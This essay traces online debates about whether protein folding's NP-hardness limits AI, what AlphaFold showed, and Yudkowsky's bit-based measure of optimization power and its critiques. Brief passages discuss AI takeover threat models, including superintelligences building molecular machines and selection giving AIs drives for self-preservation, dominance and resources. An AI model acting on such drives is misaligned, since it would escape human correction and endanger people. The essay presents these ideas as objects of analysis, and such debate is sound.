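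Lattice folding became linked to real proteins because biochemists believed that a protein's natural shape is its lowest-energy state, or close to it. In the early 1960s they had found that some small proteins refold on their own. Theorists therefore treated structure prediction as a search for the lowest energy. J. Ngo and J. Marks (1992), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, noted that people widely believed the problem was intractable, but that nobody could rule out an efficient method without a proper analysis. Their model was more chemically detailed than the lattice, but their analysis also concerned finding the minimum. None of these proofs shows that a real protein chain reaches its energy minimum.

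Physical simulation was slow for a reason unrelated to NP-hardness. According to American Scientist, detailed models needed hours of computer time to simulate a few picoseconds. At an hour per picosecond, a fold that takes a millisecond would need more than 100,000 years of computing.

### The thread of 2012

Karnofsky (2012) criticized Yudkowsky's institute from a charity evaluator's standpoint in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Commenters began to argue about whether an AI could invent molecular machines by computation alone.

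One participant thought that atom-by-atom simulation was hopeless, because even an AI a trillion times faster than all the world's computers combined would need decades to simulate the creation of one self-replicating machine. Another replied that a perfect answer wasn't necessary, since volunteers were already finding good protein folds in an online game called Foldit, and that an AI could soon surpass them as computing power grew exponentially. A skeptic answered that models of protein folding were generally at least NP-hard, so exponential improvement was unlikely.

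The skeptic is right about methods that guarantee the best fold, because faster computers help little when the work grows exponentially. But the Foldit players didn't have that guarantee or need it.

Someone then pointed out that proteins do fold, and quickly, so either nature can solve NP-hard problems after all, or protein folding isn't NP-hard, or nature uses a good approximation that may not work for every protein. Someone else replied that it couldn't be an approximation, because whatever happens in nature is by definition protein folding. The first person explained that "protein folding" had meant finding the fold that minimizes some mathematical function. That explanation ended this part of the argument, which had been about the meaning of the term.

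A commenter with a doctorate in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, said that the approximation was the right answer. Most random chains of amino acids never settle into a repeatable shape, and many copies of one make "a gummy mess". Evolution has kept the rare chains that do settle. Even with the help of other proteins, called chaperones, some new proteins misfold and the cell has to destroy them.

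The thread also discussed Levinthal's paradox, the observation that a protein could not find its shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. At a trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take over 10³⁵ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The paradox rules out random search, but it doesn't show that folding is a hard problem. One participant compared a protein to a marble thrown into a conical hollow, which can take trillions of paths and still ends up at the bottom.

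The most accurate forecast in the thread came from a commenter with a background in biology, who thought that people might one day predict protein folds by using rules of thumb, without modeling each atom. The commenter compared this to chess, which they had once hoped to solve completely. They gave up after estimating that it had about 10⁶⁸ legal positions, but chess programs beat people anyway by using rules of thumb.

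The skeptics in these discussions came from several fields. JoshuaZ, in a reply collected in *All of kalla724's Comments + Replies*, wrote that his background in mathematics and computer science made him doubt rapid self-improvement, while kalla724's apparent background in neuroscience led to doubts that an AI could manipulate people. He took this as a sign of severe barriers in many areas. People may also know the difficulties of their own field best and underestimate how often someone finds a way around them.

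### Yudkowsky's claim in 2013

The argument resumed the next year in the discussion of a report by Yudkowsky on returns to research effort. A reader suggested that an AI might improve faster if NP-complete problems, which apparently included protein folding, were easier to solve. Yudkowsky replied that protein folding cannot be NP-hard, because physics is not known to solve NP-hard problems and folding involves no new physics. He soon made the same claim about everything that has ever physically happened on Earth.

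Tyrrell McAllister, another commenter, had trouble making sense of this, because "NP-hard" describes a problem with infinitely many possible inputs, not a single event. Finding a short route through ten cities shows nothing about the other inputs to the traveling salesman problem. Yudkowsky made the same mistake when he considered a chain of 20,000 amino acids that evolution could improve by changing just one. Each could change to any of 19 others, which gives 380,000 variants to search, so he concluded that the problem wasn't NP-hard. As someone replied, a traveling salesman problem with two cities is trivial, but the general problem is still NP-hard.

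A narrower version of Yudkowsky's claim, about predicting the shape a chain will actually reach within a reasonable time, is probably right. If the chain gets stuck in a poor fold, that fold is the correct answer, even if a better one exists. A quantum computer could in principle simulate the process efficiently, so the prediction could be NP-hard only if quantum computers could solve every problem in NP quickly, which few specialists expect. That still doesn't guarantee a fast method for an ordinary computer, which may need exponential time to simulate some quantum systems exactly.

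The better objection was about protein design. Organisms have no use for a protein that takes too long to fold, so evolution never has to deal with the worst case, but an AI looking for a protein to do a particular job might. It would have to work backwards from a result to a chain of amino acids that produces it, which can be much harder than predicting what a given chain will do. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had produced the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, without solving any hard cases of NP-hard problems, and he saw no reason why an improved ribosome would require solving them.

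Another participant wondered whether folding could, at worst, behave like a secure hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only way to get a desired output is to keep trying inputs. Yudkowsky replied that changing one letter of the input changes a secure hash completely, so if proteins worked that way, small mutations could never produce slightly better ones, and evolution would have had nothing to select. This argument shows that folding is fairly orderly among proteins similar to existing ones, but it is much weaker evidence about very different proteins, where evolution hasn't searched. Shulman likewise thought that there were certainly more interesting proteins near the known ones, since evolution keeps producing them, but that the evidence about more distant ones was weaker.

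### Soap bubbles and stuck proteins

Shulman also quoted Aaronson's 2005 paper *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, which surveys proposals for solving NP-complete problems by physical means. In one proposal, you put pegs between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, and the soap film is supposed to form the shortest network connecting the pegs. Finding that network is NP-hard, and Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor had used soap films to argue that P = NP.

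Aaronson bought glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap and tested soap films with three to seven pegs. The film usually found the shortest network with three or four pegs, but did worse with more. Dipping the same arrangement twice could give two different networks, and some failed to connect all the pegs. Even with four or five pegs, the film could take about ten seconds to settle. He compared the film to a rock that stays in a mountain crevice even though it could reach a lower place by first rolling up and over the edge.

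A protein can get stuck in the same way. Aaronson thought it likely that natural proteins had evolved to avoid such traps, because an organism would suffer if its proteins folded unpredictably. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, are an exception. But he saw no reason to expect the same speed or reliability from an artificial protein built to represent a hard logic problem. In a later comment on his blog, under *More “tweets”*, he said he expected a truly hard instance to get stuck and never reach the best fold.

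This supports Yudkowsky's view that cells don't solve hard instances of NP-hard problems. It also supports his critics, since the general problem can be as hard as the theorists proved even though every natural protein is easy to fold. Aaronson's wording in *P vs. NP for Dummies* avoids the confusion, because his list of NP-complete problems includes "optimally folding proteins", and a cell doesn't need an optimal fold.

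### What AlphaFold showed

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, showed that computers could predict the shapes of many natural proteins well enough to be useful. It competed in a contest where teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect how many amino acids lie close to their measured positions. A score of about 90 is considered comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 in the hardest category. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

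The skeptics of 2012 were therefore wrong to infer from NP-hardness that rapid progress was unlikely. Naam used protein folding to argue against an intelligence explosion, and Gwern's introduction to that argument simply refers the reader to AlphaFold 2.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, and enough of these clues narrow down the shape. AlphaFold doesn't simulate a protein's atoms as they fold, and it did not provide a fast method for lattice folding. Its success supports a guess from the 2012 thread that existing experiments might already contain the information an AI needed, although people had to do those experiments first.

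In 2021, AlphaFold 2 gave confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many stretches of those proteins have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules. Predictions of how a protein moves between several shapes remain less reliable.

Protein design, which Yudkowsky's scenario actually needed, has advanced too. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with AlphaFold's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper. BindCraft, a design program published in 2025, proposes proteins that attach to a chosen target. In its developers' tests, between 10% and 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target. Efficient new enzymes are harder to design, because an enzyme has to hold several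 atoms in exactly the right places during a reaction. As of 2026, designers still rely on laboratory tests to find out which of their proteins work.

### Whether evolution made it predictable

Yudkowsky has said that AI's success with proteins was essentially predictable. He reasoned that because proteins fold reliably and evolution has repeatedly found useful ones, the problem must have a structure that a machine could learn given enough data and computing power. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* (2025), by the LessWrong user milanrosko, argues that evolution had billions of years and a vast number of organisms to search with, and kept only the chains that fold well. Its success therefore shows only that a small, special set of proteins is tractable. On this view, AlphaFold works because it learned the regularities of that set, and any program specialized to the set must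 fail outside it.

The first half of this is right, and close to what Aaronson had written twenty years earlier. It also identifies a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. Evolution could have found proteins that fold reliably for reasons too complicated for any practical program to learn. Small mutations often leave a protein working, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The claim that prediction must fail outside the set of natural proteins goes too far. One objector pointed out that for many ways of expanding the set, no theorem shows that prediction becomes intractable. milanrosko answered that the argument had always rested on entropy, and that NP-hardness was just a convenient way to frame it. The idea is roughly that a wider set of proteins can vary without limit, so at some point a trained program no longer contains the information needed to predict them. That is plausible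 for arbitrary chains, but it doesn't establish where prediction starts to fail. Designed proteins are a test, since many have no natural relatives, and programs like AlphaFold often predict their structures well. Designers routinely use such predictions to decide which candidates to make. They favor very stable proteins with simple shapes, which are much like the special cases that Yudkowsky says he had in mind in 2008.

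milanrosko also suggested that on a grid, folding can represent any computation, so that some instances might run forever. This can't be true of finding the best fold of a finite chain. Such a chain has only finitely many folds on a grid, and a computer that tries them all will eventually finish, even if it takes longer than the age of the universe.

### The argument without the phrase

Most of the disagreement disappears when both sides' claims are restated without the terms "protein folding" and "NP-hard". The skeptics' claim becomes that no fast method finds the lowest-energy arrangement of every possible amino acid chain. Yudkowsky would agree, since he assumed P ≠ NP and wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to solve NP-hard problems. His own claim becomes that real chains reach their shapes by ordinary physics, without necessarily finding the lowest energy, and the better-informed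 skeptics said the same.

They would still disagree about how soon a computer could predict and design proteins well enough to build something new with them, and how much laboratory work that would take. One participant in the 2013 thread tried to estimate the computing time. Starting from a 2008 project that had designed a simple enzyme on volunteers' computers, the commenter guessed that an AI twenty years later could design molecular machines in about two years with existing algorithms. Algorithms a million times better, which the commenter thought reasonable by comparison with chess, would cut this to ten minutes (the correct figure is about one minute). Even without better algorithms, the commenter's range was from days to twenty years, and several of the inputs were guesses. But the commenter was estimating the relevant quantity, which a theorem about lattice folding could not have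 provided.

Whether an AI would need laboratory work is still disputed. In 2012 kalla724 and others expected that an AI would need physical experiments before it could build molecular machines, and one of them concluded that it would then advance only at the pace of human science. For some kinds of protein, better predictions have greatly reduced the number of candidates a laboratory has to test. But this doesn't show that an AI could go from a protein that sticks to its target to a working molecular factory without testing anything along the way.

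## Optimization as a substitute for intelligence, and the attempt to measure it in bits

Evolution kept coming up in the arguments about proteins because it had produced designs that human engineers could not. Yet it seems wrong to call evolution intelligent, since it has no brain and no plans. Yudkowsky called both evolution and human designers optimization processes. He hoped the term would let people discuss very capable machines without arguing over what intelligence is, and in 2008 he proposed a way to measure in bits how much such a process achieves.

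### The mathematical term and the borrowed one

In mathematics, an optimization problem consists of a set of allowed options and an objective, a rule that gives each option a number. Solving the problem means finding the option with the highest number, or the lowest if the goal is to minimize it. Suppose a farmer has 40 meters of fence and wants the rectangular pen with the largest area. A pen w meters wide is 20 − w meters long, so its area is w(20 − w), and the options are the widths from 0 to 20. The best width is 10, for an area of 100 square meters. The method of finding that width is not part of the problem. The farmer could use calculus, try every whole number, or start at any width and keep adjusting it while the area grows.

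In Yudkowsky's sense, an optimization process is anything that steers outcomes toward a target. It doesn't need a written objective, its options may be states of the whole world, and it doesn't have to find the best one. His example in *Optimization* (2008) was a Toyota Corolla. If you rearranged its roughly 10²⁹ atoms at random, you would almost never get any vehicle. The Corolla isn't optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but he called it optimized because its designers had to hit a tiny target to produce it.

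Since at least 2002, Yudkowsky had wanted a word for what minds and evolution have in common. That September Gordon Worley, another SL4 subscriber, advised against using "intelligence" for evolution. Yudkowsky replied with a set of definitions in *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (2002), where he called the common element "work" or "nonaccidental success". An intelligence succeeds by using an internal model of some part of reality, while evolution succeeds without one. He counted reproduction as evolution's goal because it explains features of very different organisms, and he saw nothing comparable in the behavior of stars.

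The message makes the comparison that "optimization" later expressed, though it doesn't use the word. It also distinguishes systems that have an internal model from those that don't. The later term covers both, which caused some of the problems with it.

### Metzger on natural selection

By January 2004 Yudkowsky was calling intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process" than natural selection. He was arguing with Perry Metzger, who ran a cryptography mailing list, about whether natural selection must apply to superintelligences. If it did, those that seized resources and copied themselves might eventually win out, whatever goals designers had given the first ones. Metzger thought that avoiding selection would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because selection follows from limited resources and competing actors that can pass on their characteristics.

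Yudkowsky answered that a noticeable amount of selection requires limited resources and six other conditions. Metzger (2004), in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, replied to each of those six.

| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's reply | What one would need to know about superintelligences |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent death, which frees resources | Many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve, and the less prepared will go on dying | How often they are destroyed |
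| Competing types with heritable characteristics | Any change creates competing types | How many independent ones there are |
| Substantial variation in those characteristics | A little is enough at the start, and even different experiences count | How exactly they copy themselves |
| Substantial differences in reproductive success | Slight advantages compound | How much faster some types multiply |
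| A correlation between characteristics and success | This is crucial for DNA, but less so for beings that design their descendants | Whether winners win because of what they inherited |
| Many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in about six to twelve | How often new versions replace old ones |

Some of these replies are good. Selection doesn't need death while a population can still grow, because the faster-growing type makes up a rising share. But the reply about slight advantages works only over many generations. A type that multiplies 1% faster than its rivals and starts as one in a thousand needs about 700 generations to become the majority. After ten generations it has gained only about 10% on them. Animal breeders get quick results because they choose which few animals may breed, which makes differences in reproductive success very large.

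Yudkowsky also wrote that selection uses up variation, and Metzger replied that he saw billions of species. Selection reduces variation within a population, but new copying errors replenish it. An AI that checked its copies against the original could make almost no such errors. In another exchange, with Eugene Leitl, Yudkowsky suggested that all superintelligences might behave alike from the outside, for example by expanding at the speed of light, leaving no differences for selection to act on. Leitl asked why he thought he could predict that.

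Metzger's largest concession was that he expected future beings to design their descendants deliberately instead of relying on blind mutation. He still called this evolution, a word he also used for changes in companies, societies and investment strategies. Part of his dispute with Yudkowsky was therefore verbal, because without that word they could agree that intelligent beings would do much of the designing. They would still disagree about whether competition among many AIs would determine which designs last. Yudkowsky's list of conditions made that disagreement testable, at least in principle, because a given group of AIs either meets each condition or doesn't.

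Philosophers later took up the same question. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich answered Dan Hendrycks's argument that AIs will undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they describe evolution as Darwinian to different degrees in several respects, and as less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct more of it. Yudkowsky's conditions also seem better treated as matters of degree, since they depend on the words "frequent", "substantial" and "many".

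### "Really powerful optimization process"

Yudkowsky and others at his institute sometimes called a superintelligence a "really powerful optimization process". Davis, Grognor and greenrd explain in *Really Powerful Optimization Process* that "artificial intelligence" can suggest something humanlike, but a machine without humanlike traits or feelings could still change the future drastically. Yudkowsky argued more bluntly that if an AI wipes out humanity, you are dead even if you say it is mechanical and therefore not really intelligent.

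One LessWrong commenter objected that the new name assumed what its users needed to prove, and compared it to renaming the Moon the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball" during an argument about whether the Moon is made of Gouda. The commenter thought the phrase might look to an impartial observer like "a sneaky and un-called-for attempt to shift ...". Others replied that introducing a concept doesn't assert that anything fits it, and that the phrase was meant to remove bad assumptions that came with "intelligence".

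Another participant in that discussion complained, more specifically, that people moved from one kind of optimizer to another without noticing, because the same word covers both. A program that improves an airplane wing by testing millions of shapes in a fluid simulator is an optimizer in the mathematical sense, with an objective, a set of options and a search, but it doesn't change any real wing. To improve wings in the world, a system would have to build a model of the world, search within that model and then act on what it found.

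The complaint is serious because I. J. Good's argument would require the second kind of system. A process that powerfully steers the world toward outcomes people don't want is dangerous almost by definition. Whether a particular AI would be such a process is an open question, and anyone who calls every advanced AI a really powerful optimization process assumes the answer is yes. But the phrase is harmless in a claim about what would follow if someone built one.

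### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky set out his measure in September 2008 and returned to it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. You list the possible outcomes and rank them by the preferences of the process you are measuring. Then you find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome it achieved:

bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a driver can park in any of eight spaces, prefers to be near the door, and gets the second-nearest space. Two of the eight outcomes, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the driver scores 2 bits. The nearest space would score 3 bits and the farthest 0. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

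Because the scores are logarithms, they can be added across unrelated tasks. A process that achieves 2 bits on one task and 3 bits on another has landed in the best 1/4 of outcomes on the first and the best 1/8 on the second. Together that is 1/32 of the combinations, or 5 bits. A score also translates into the average number of random tries needed to do as well, which is four for a 2-bit result and about a million for a 20-bit one.

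But the score depends on how you divide the world into outcomes. Suppose the driver doesn't care whether the car faces forwards or backwards. If you count the two directions as separate outcomes for only some of the spaces, the score changes even though the car is parked in the same place.

| Outcomes you list | At least as good | Total | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight spaces | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Direction added for the six worst spaces | 2 | 14 | 2.81 |
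| Direction added for the two best spaces | 4 | 10 | 1.32 |
| Direction added for all eight | 4 | 16 | 2 |

You can prevent this by giving each outcome a weight, so that the two halves of a divided outcome share the original's weight. Yudkowsky's definition allows for such weights, which mathematicians call a measure, and he described them as the probabilities the outcomes would have "in the absence of optimization". If a careless driver would end up in one of the two best spaces half the time anyway, getting the second-best is worth only 1 bit.

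The number of bits always depends on a baseline. In the parking lot example, you could choose one by watching careless drivers, but it is much harder to say what the world would be like without a superintelligence or natural selection.

### Effort, speed and easy problems

The name "optimization power" drew criticism from the beginning. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, pointed out in September that if you ignore the time, the resources and the number of options tried, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. In October he complained that the measure had little to do with the usual ways of judging optimization methods, and suggested calling it a "factor" instead.

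In physics, power is energy per unit of time, so a motor that lifts a load in a minute is more powerful than one that takes a year to lift the same load. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power in bits does not take time into account. In *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2012 discussion, one reader asked whether the unit should be bits per second. Another objected that the score would then rise with clock speed, and that "you can't make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding it up a billionfold."

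Yudkowsky took resources into account in his measure of intelligence. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* describes this measure as optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system. Hanson, who preferred economic concepts throughout the debate, said that simply dividing by resources made little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but random guessing would need about a trillion tries to match the first and a trillion trillion to match the second, so the second is probably much better designed.

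Mahoney raised a related problem in reply to someone else's proposal to define intelligence by output and resource use. By that definition, Mahoney wrote, a one-line program that prints the word "paperclip" forever is intelligent, since it produces a lot of text using few resources. He thought that nobody can define useful output above their own level of intelligence, and that we have to rely on tests by larger systems, such as the economy (measured in dollars) and evolution (measured in descendants).

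A more damaging objection was that a tiny target can be easy to hit. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, observed that even in a gigantic space the search is trivial if every step toward the target visibly improves the result. A larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if nothing indicates where it is. Tyler gave the example of finding the smallest prime between a million and a billion, and then between a million and a trillion. Both searches take the same work and return 1,000,003, but the answer scores about 30 bits in the first and about 40 in the second.

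A commenter named Toby offered an extreme case, a program that must output ten million binary digits with no two adjacent digits the same. Only two sequences qualify, 0101... and 1010..., so success scores 9,999,999 bits. If the digits must instead form an MP3 file of a pleasant song, far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet the second problem is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

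Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy because a person immediately sees a short program that solves it. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only submit guesses and be told "right" or "wrong". He wanted to distinguish how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. This distinction resolves most of the dispute, since both sides can accept that the alternating digits score nearly ten million bits and that producing them takes almost no intelligence.

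Yudkowsky introduced the measure "to quantify the power of a mind or mindlike process", and Legg was right that a trivial program with a huge score is not a powerful mind in any ordinary sense. In a later thread, someone compared subtraction with satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. You can set up an instance of each so that a random guess is equally likely to be right. The measure then gives the same score to a pocket calculator and to a machine that could solve every problem in NP quickly, even though the difference between the two mattered a great deal to the people who argued from NP-hardness.

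Solved games caused a similar confusion. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and they had a program that never loses. A reader named David had suggested that climbing a single hill takes less optimization power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if a random choice would be equally unlikely to hit either. Yudkowsky replied that this argument seemed to imply that playing checkers requires no optimization power, since the program's moves are as predetermined as water running downhill. He thought David had in mind how impressive a solution is, which needs a more complicated measure. Tyler protested that a solution can be known and still have taken optimization to produce, which doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's formula. By that formula, the checkers program scores the same whether it works out its moves or looks them up, as long as it gets the same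 results. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, but the machine had to find good moves in every game.

### Yudkowsky's caveats

Yudkowsky attached ten caveats to his definition. The most important is that for nearly all real problems nobody can calculate the number of bits. He regarded the measure as an ideal that practical methods approximate, like perfect reasoning about probabilities. This is reasonable, but it means that people in the debate who said an AI would have vastly more optimization power than humanity had no figure to support the comparison.

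Others concern how to tell what a process prefers. Hanson had remarked in September that you can explain any behavior as the optimization of some set of preferences. Yudkowsky answered that attributing a goal to something has to shorten your description of what it does. Suppose you flip a coin 30 times and say that a hidden mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. Specifying what the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as recording the flips, so positing the mind explains nothing. But you may be unable to predict any of Deep Blue's chess moves and still predict correctly that it will win, so it is useful to describe it in terms of a goal.

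He also called highly optimized events strong evidence that an optimization process produced them. A reader found an error in this that is familiar to statisticians. The formula counts every outcome at least as good as the one observed, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the observed outcome itself is under each hypothesis. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 times.

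### Hanson's question about wealth

In the comments on the October post, Hanson asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power in the ordinary sense, "which also allow people to achieve apriori unlikely goals". One reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when you buy a phone that clever engineers designed. Yudkowsky replied only that he didn't equate intelligence with bits in a single domain, and that his next post would cover the matter. He had already told another reader that a man who loses his limbs becomes less powerful but not less intelligent.

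Yudkowsky's formula can't distinguish an heir who pays for a bridge from an engineer who persuades a town to build the same bridge, because the outcome is the same. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, accepted this in 2012. He wrote that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant by this measure. He did not consider this a drawback, because the aim was to measure how powerful a system actually is.

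In *Seq Rerun Intelligence in Economics*, a commenter tried to measure the skill alone, estimating that over fifty years the investor Warren Buffett had used at most a few bytes (of eight bits each) more information than the market average. If that is roughly right, a tiny advantage in information can have enormous effects when it is repeated for decades and applied to a growing fortune. To predict what an AI could do, you would therefore need to know about its money, machines and access to the world as well as how well it thinks. Hanson's question is factual, and it remains after you drop the word "optimization".

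### Armstrong's problems with the measure

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong looked for a fully defined version of the measure and didn't find one. He noticed that Yudkowsky's bits measure how hard a solution would be to find by chance, but not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. One reader considered this an advantage because the measure shows that the problem leaves little room for improvement. That may be so, but people who worry about AI want to know how much an AI would change the world.

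Returning to exhaustive search in the same thread, Armstrong argued that the measure accounts for time indirectly. An AI that will be destroyed in a year, and spends that year trying options one by one, achieves nothing and scores zero. Tyler replied that the same search would then score differently if it ran for ten minutes than if it ran for ten years. Armstrong agreed. He thought the score belongs to a particular system, with its hardware and circumstances, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. This resolves the objection about time, but it means you can't work out a program's score by studying the program alone.

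Armstrong soon found that a measure based only on ranking outcomes can't deal with risk. Suppose eight outcomes are worth 0 to 7 points, and a plan has an even chance of getting the best (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit). The plan averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. If the best outcome were worth ten trillion points instead of 7, the plan would be far better than the certain second best, but both would still score 2 bits because the ranking would be the same.

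He also questioned the baseline. To calculate the score, you compare the outcome an AI brought about with others that might have happened without it. But each outcome is a state of the whole world, so a world with the AI differs from one without it at least by containing the AI. To count two such worlds as the same outcome, you have to decide which differences to ignore, and the definition doesn't include a rule for that.

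### Bottle caps and basins

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticized definitions based only on results. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and without the cap the water could end up in many other places. By the counting method the cap has hit a small target, but nobody would call it an optimizer. Readers of Yudkowsky had similarly noticed that a large oil refinery scores higher than most people if you count physical states. Filan thought you need to look at how a system works inside to tell whether it is an optimizer. That rules out bottle caps, but it removes much of the term's appeal, since Yudkowsky had wanted to recognize optimization in evolution or alien machinery without knowing the mechanism.

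Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) kept the outside view but turned to the question of what counts as an optimizing system. Flint's answer is a system that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A team building a house qualifies, because it will rebuild a wall that a storm knocks down, but a capped bottle of water doesn't, because nothing puts the water back if it spills. Yudkowsky had said much the same in a 2008 comment, when he described an optimization process as squeezing the future into a particular region "across a range of starting conditions".

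Flint's definition also covers solved games. The perfect checkers program reaches at least a draw whatever its opponent does, so it qualifies whether it searches or looks up its moves. The definition doesn't require probabilities for a world without the optimizer. But a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also qualifies, at least as a weak case, so the definition doesn't single out the systems people were worried about. It also doesn't yield a single number. You can compare two systems by the range of starting points and disturbances they can cope with, but each may do better with different disturbances.

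### The search for a better formula

In 2023 *Towards Measures of Optimisation* revisited the formula. The motivating hope was that optimization might be made precise in the way information was, which had been a vague idea until Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s how to measure it in bits. The post first replaced the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Two bits of optimization then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. Provided that you know the default, the measure no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of how finely to divide outcomes.

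One reader thought that finding the default was essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the right default would have to reflect that. The same reader imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first would score far higher.

Another reader worried that the score depends on what the observer knows, so nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Alex Altair, who was writing his own account of optimization, replied that the calculation measures how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. An observer can consider that even when they know one is present. His reply works for a known machine in a simple setting, but harder cases raise Armstrong's question again of what the world would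 be like without the optimizer.

The post then tried to account for how much better one outcome is than another by using utilities, the numbers economists assign to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the agent's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature outside. A good measure of optimization should therefore give the same result after either change.

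Neither version the post examined was satisfactory. One measured every outcome from the worst possible one. Rescaling the utilities did not change its scores, but adding an outcome far worse than all the others could, even if that outcome had no chance of happening. The other came from John Wentworth, who had shown that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the length of a certain description, measured in bits. In his version, each unit of utility amounts to one bit, so multiplying every utility by ten gives ten times as many bits for the same behavior.

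A sequel that August, *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals*, stated the requirements formally and proved that no measure can meet all of them. It also described a proposal by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that gives up one of them. The result leaves room for measures that drop a requirement, but the choice of which to drop will depend on what the measure is for. Shannon's measure didn't have this difficulty because it gives the average number of binary digits needed to encode a message, whatever it is used for.

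Altair's distinction between optimizers and agents may be the most practical response. He uses "optimization" only for movement up a ranking, and says that he has never needed utilities to understand it. Agents do need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles. On this view, Yudkowsky's formula measures optimization well enough, and Armstrong's problem with gambles belongs to a theory of agents. But the AIs that people feared would be agents, so the original debate still lacks a numerical measure for them.

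Some researchers have since asked where optimization takes effect instead of how much there is. *Domain-limited optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, compares it to electricity, which could do great damage outside the wires but reliably stays in them because engineers understand the physics. The group believes people might learn to confine optimization similarly. This would address the complaint about the wing simulator, since a search that can't affect anything outside the simulator is harmless however many bits it achieves. But nobody has an instrument that measures optimization the way a meter measures electricity in a wire.

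## "Singularity", and the choice between growth economics and optimization

Yudkowsky wanted to discuss the future of AI in terms of optimization. Hanson thought the concepts economists already used to study growth were better. When they compared their approaches in 2008, they also had to deal with the word "singularity", which people on the mailing lists had been using for several different claims.

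### Infinity at a finite date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value becomes infinite. Some kinds of growth have one. Suppose a quantity y grows at a rate equal to its own square:

dy/dt = y²

The solution is y = 1/(C − t), where t is time and C depends on the starting value. As t approaches C, the denominator shrinks to zero and y grows without bound. If y starts at 1, C is also 1, and y doubles in half a unit of time, again in a quarter, and again in an eighth. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many occur before t = 1.

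With exponential growth, where dy/dt = y, every doubling takes the same time. The quantity can become enormous, but it is finite at every date.

| Time | y when dy/dt = y² | y when dy/dt = y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.46 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.69 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.72 |

No population or economy can become infinite, so if a formula for one has a singularity at some date, the formula must fail at or before that date. A contributor to a 1998 discussion of the word "singularity" remarked that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity. For example, if dy/dt = y² is changed to dy/dt = y²(1 − y/1,000), y follows nearly the same curve while it is small, but it never passes 1,000.

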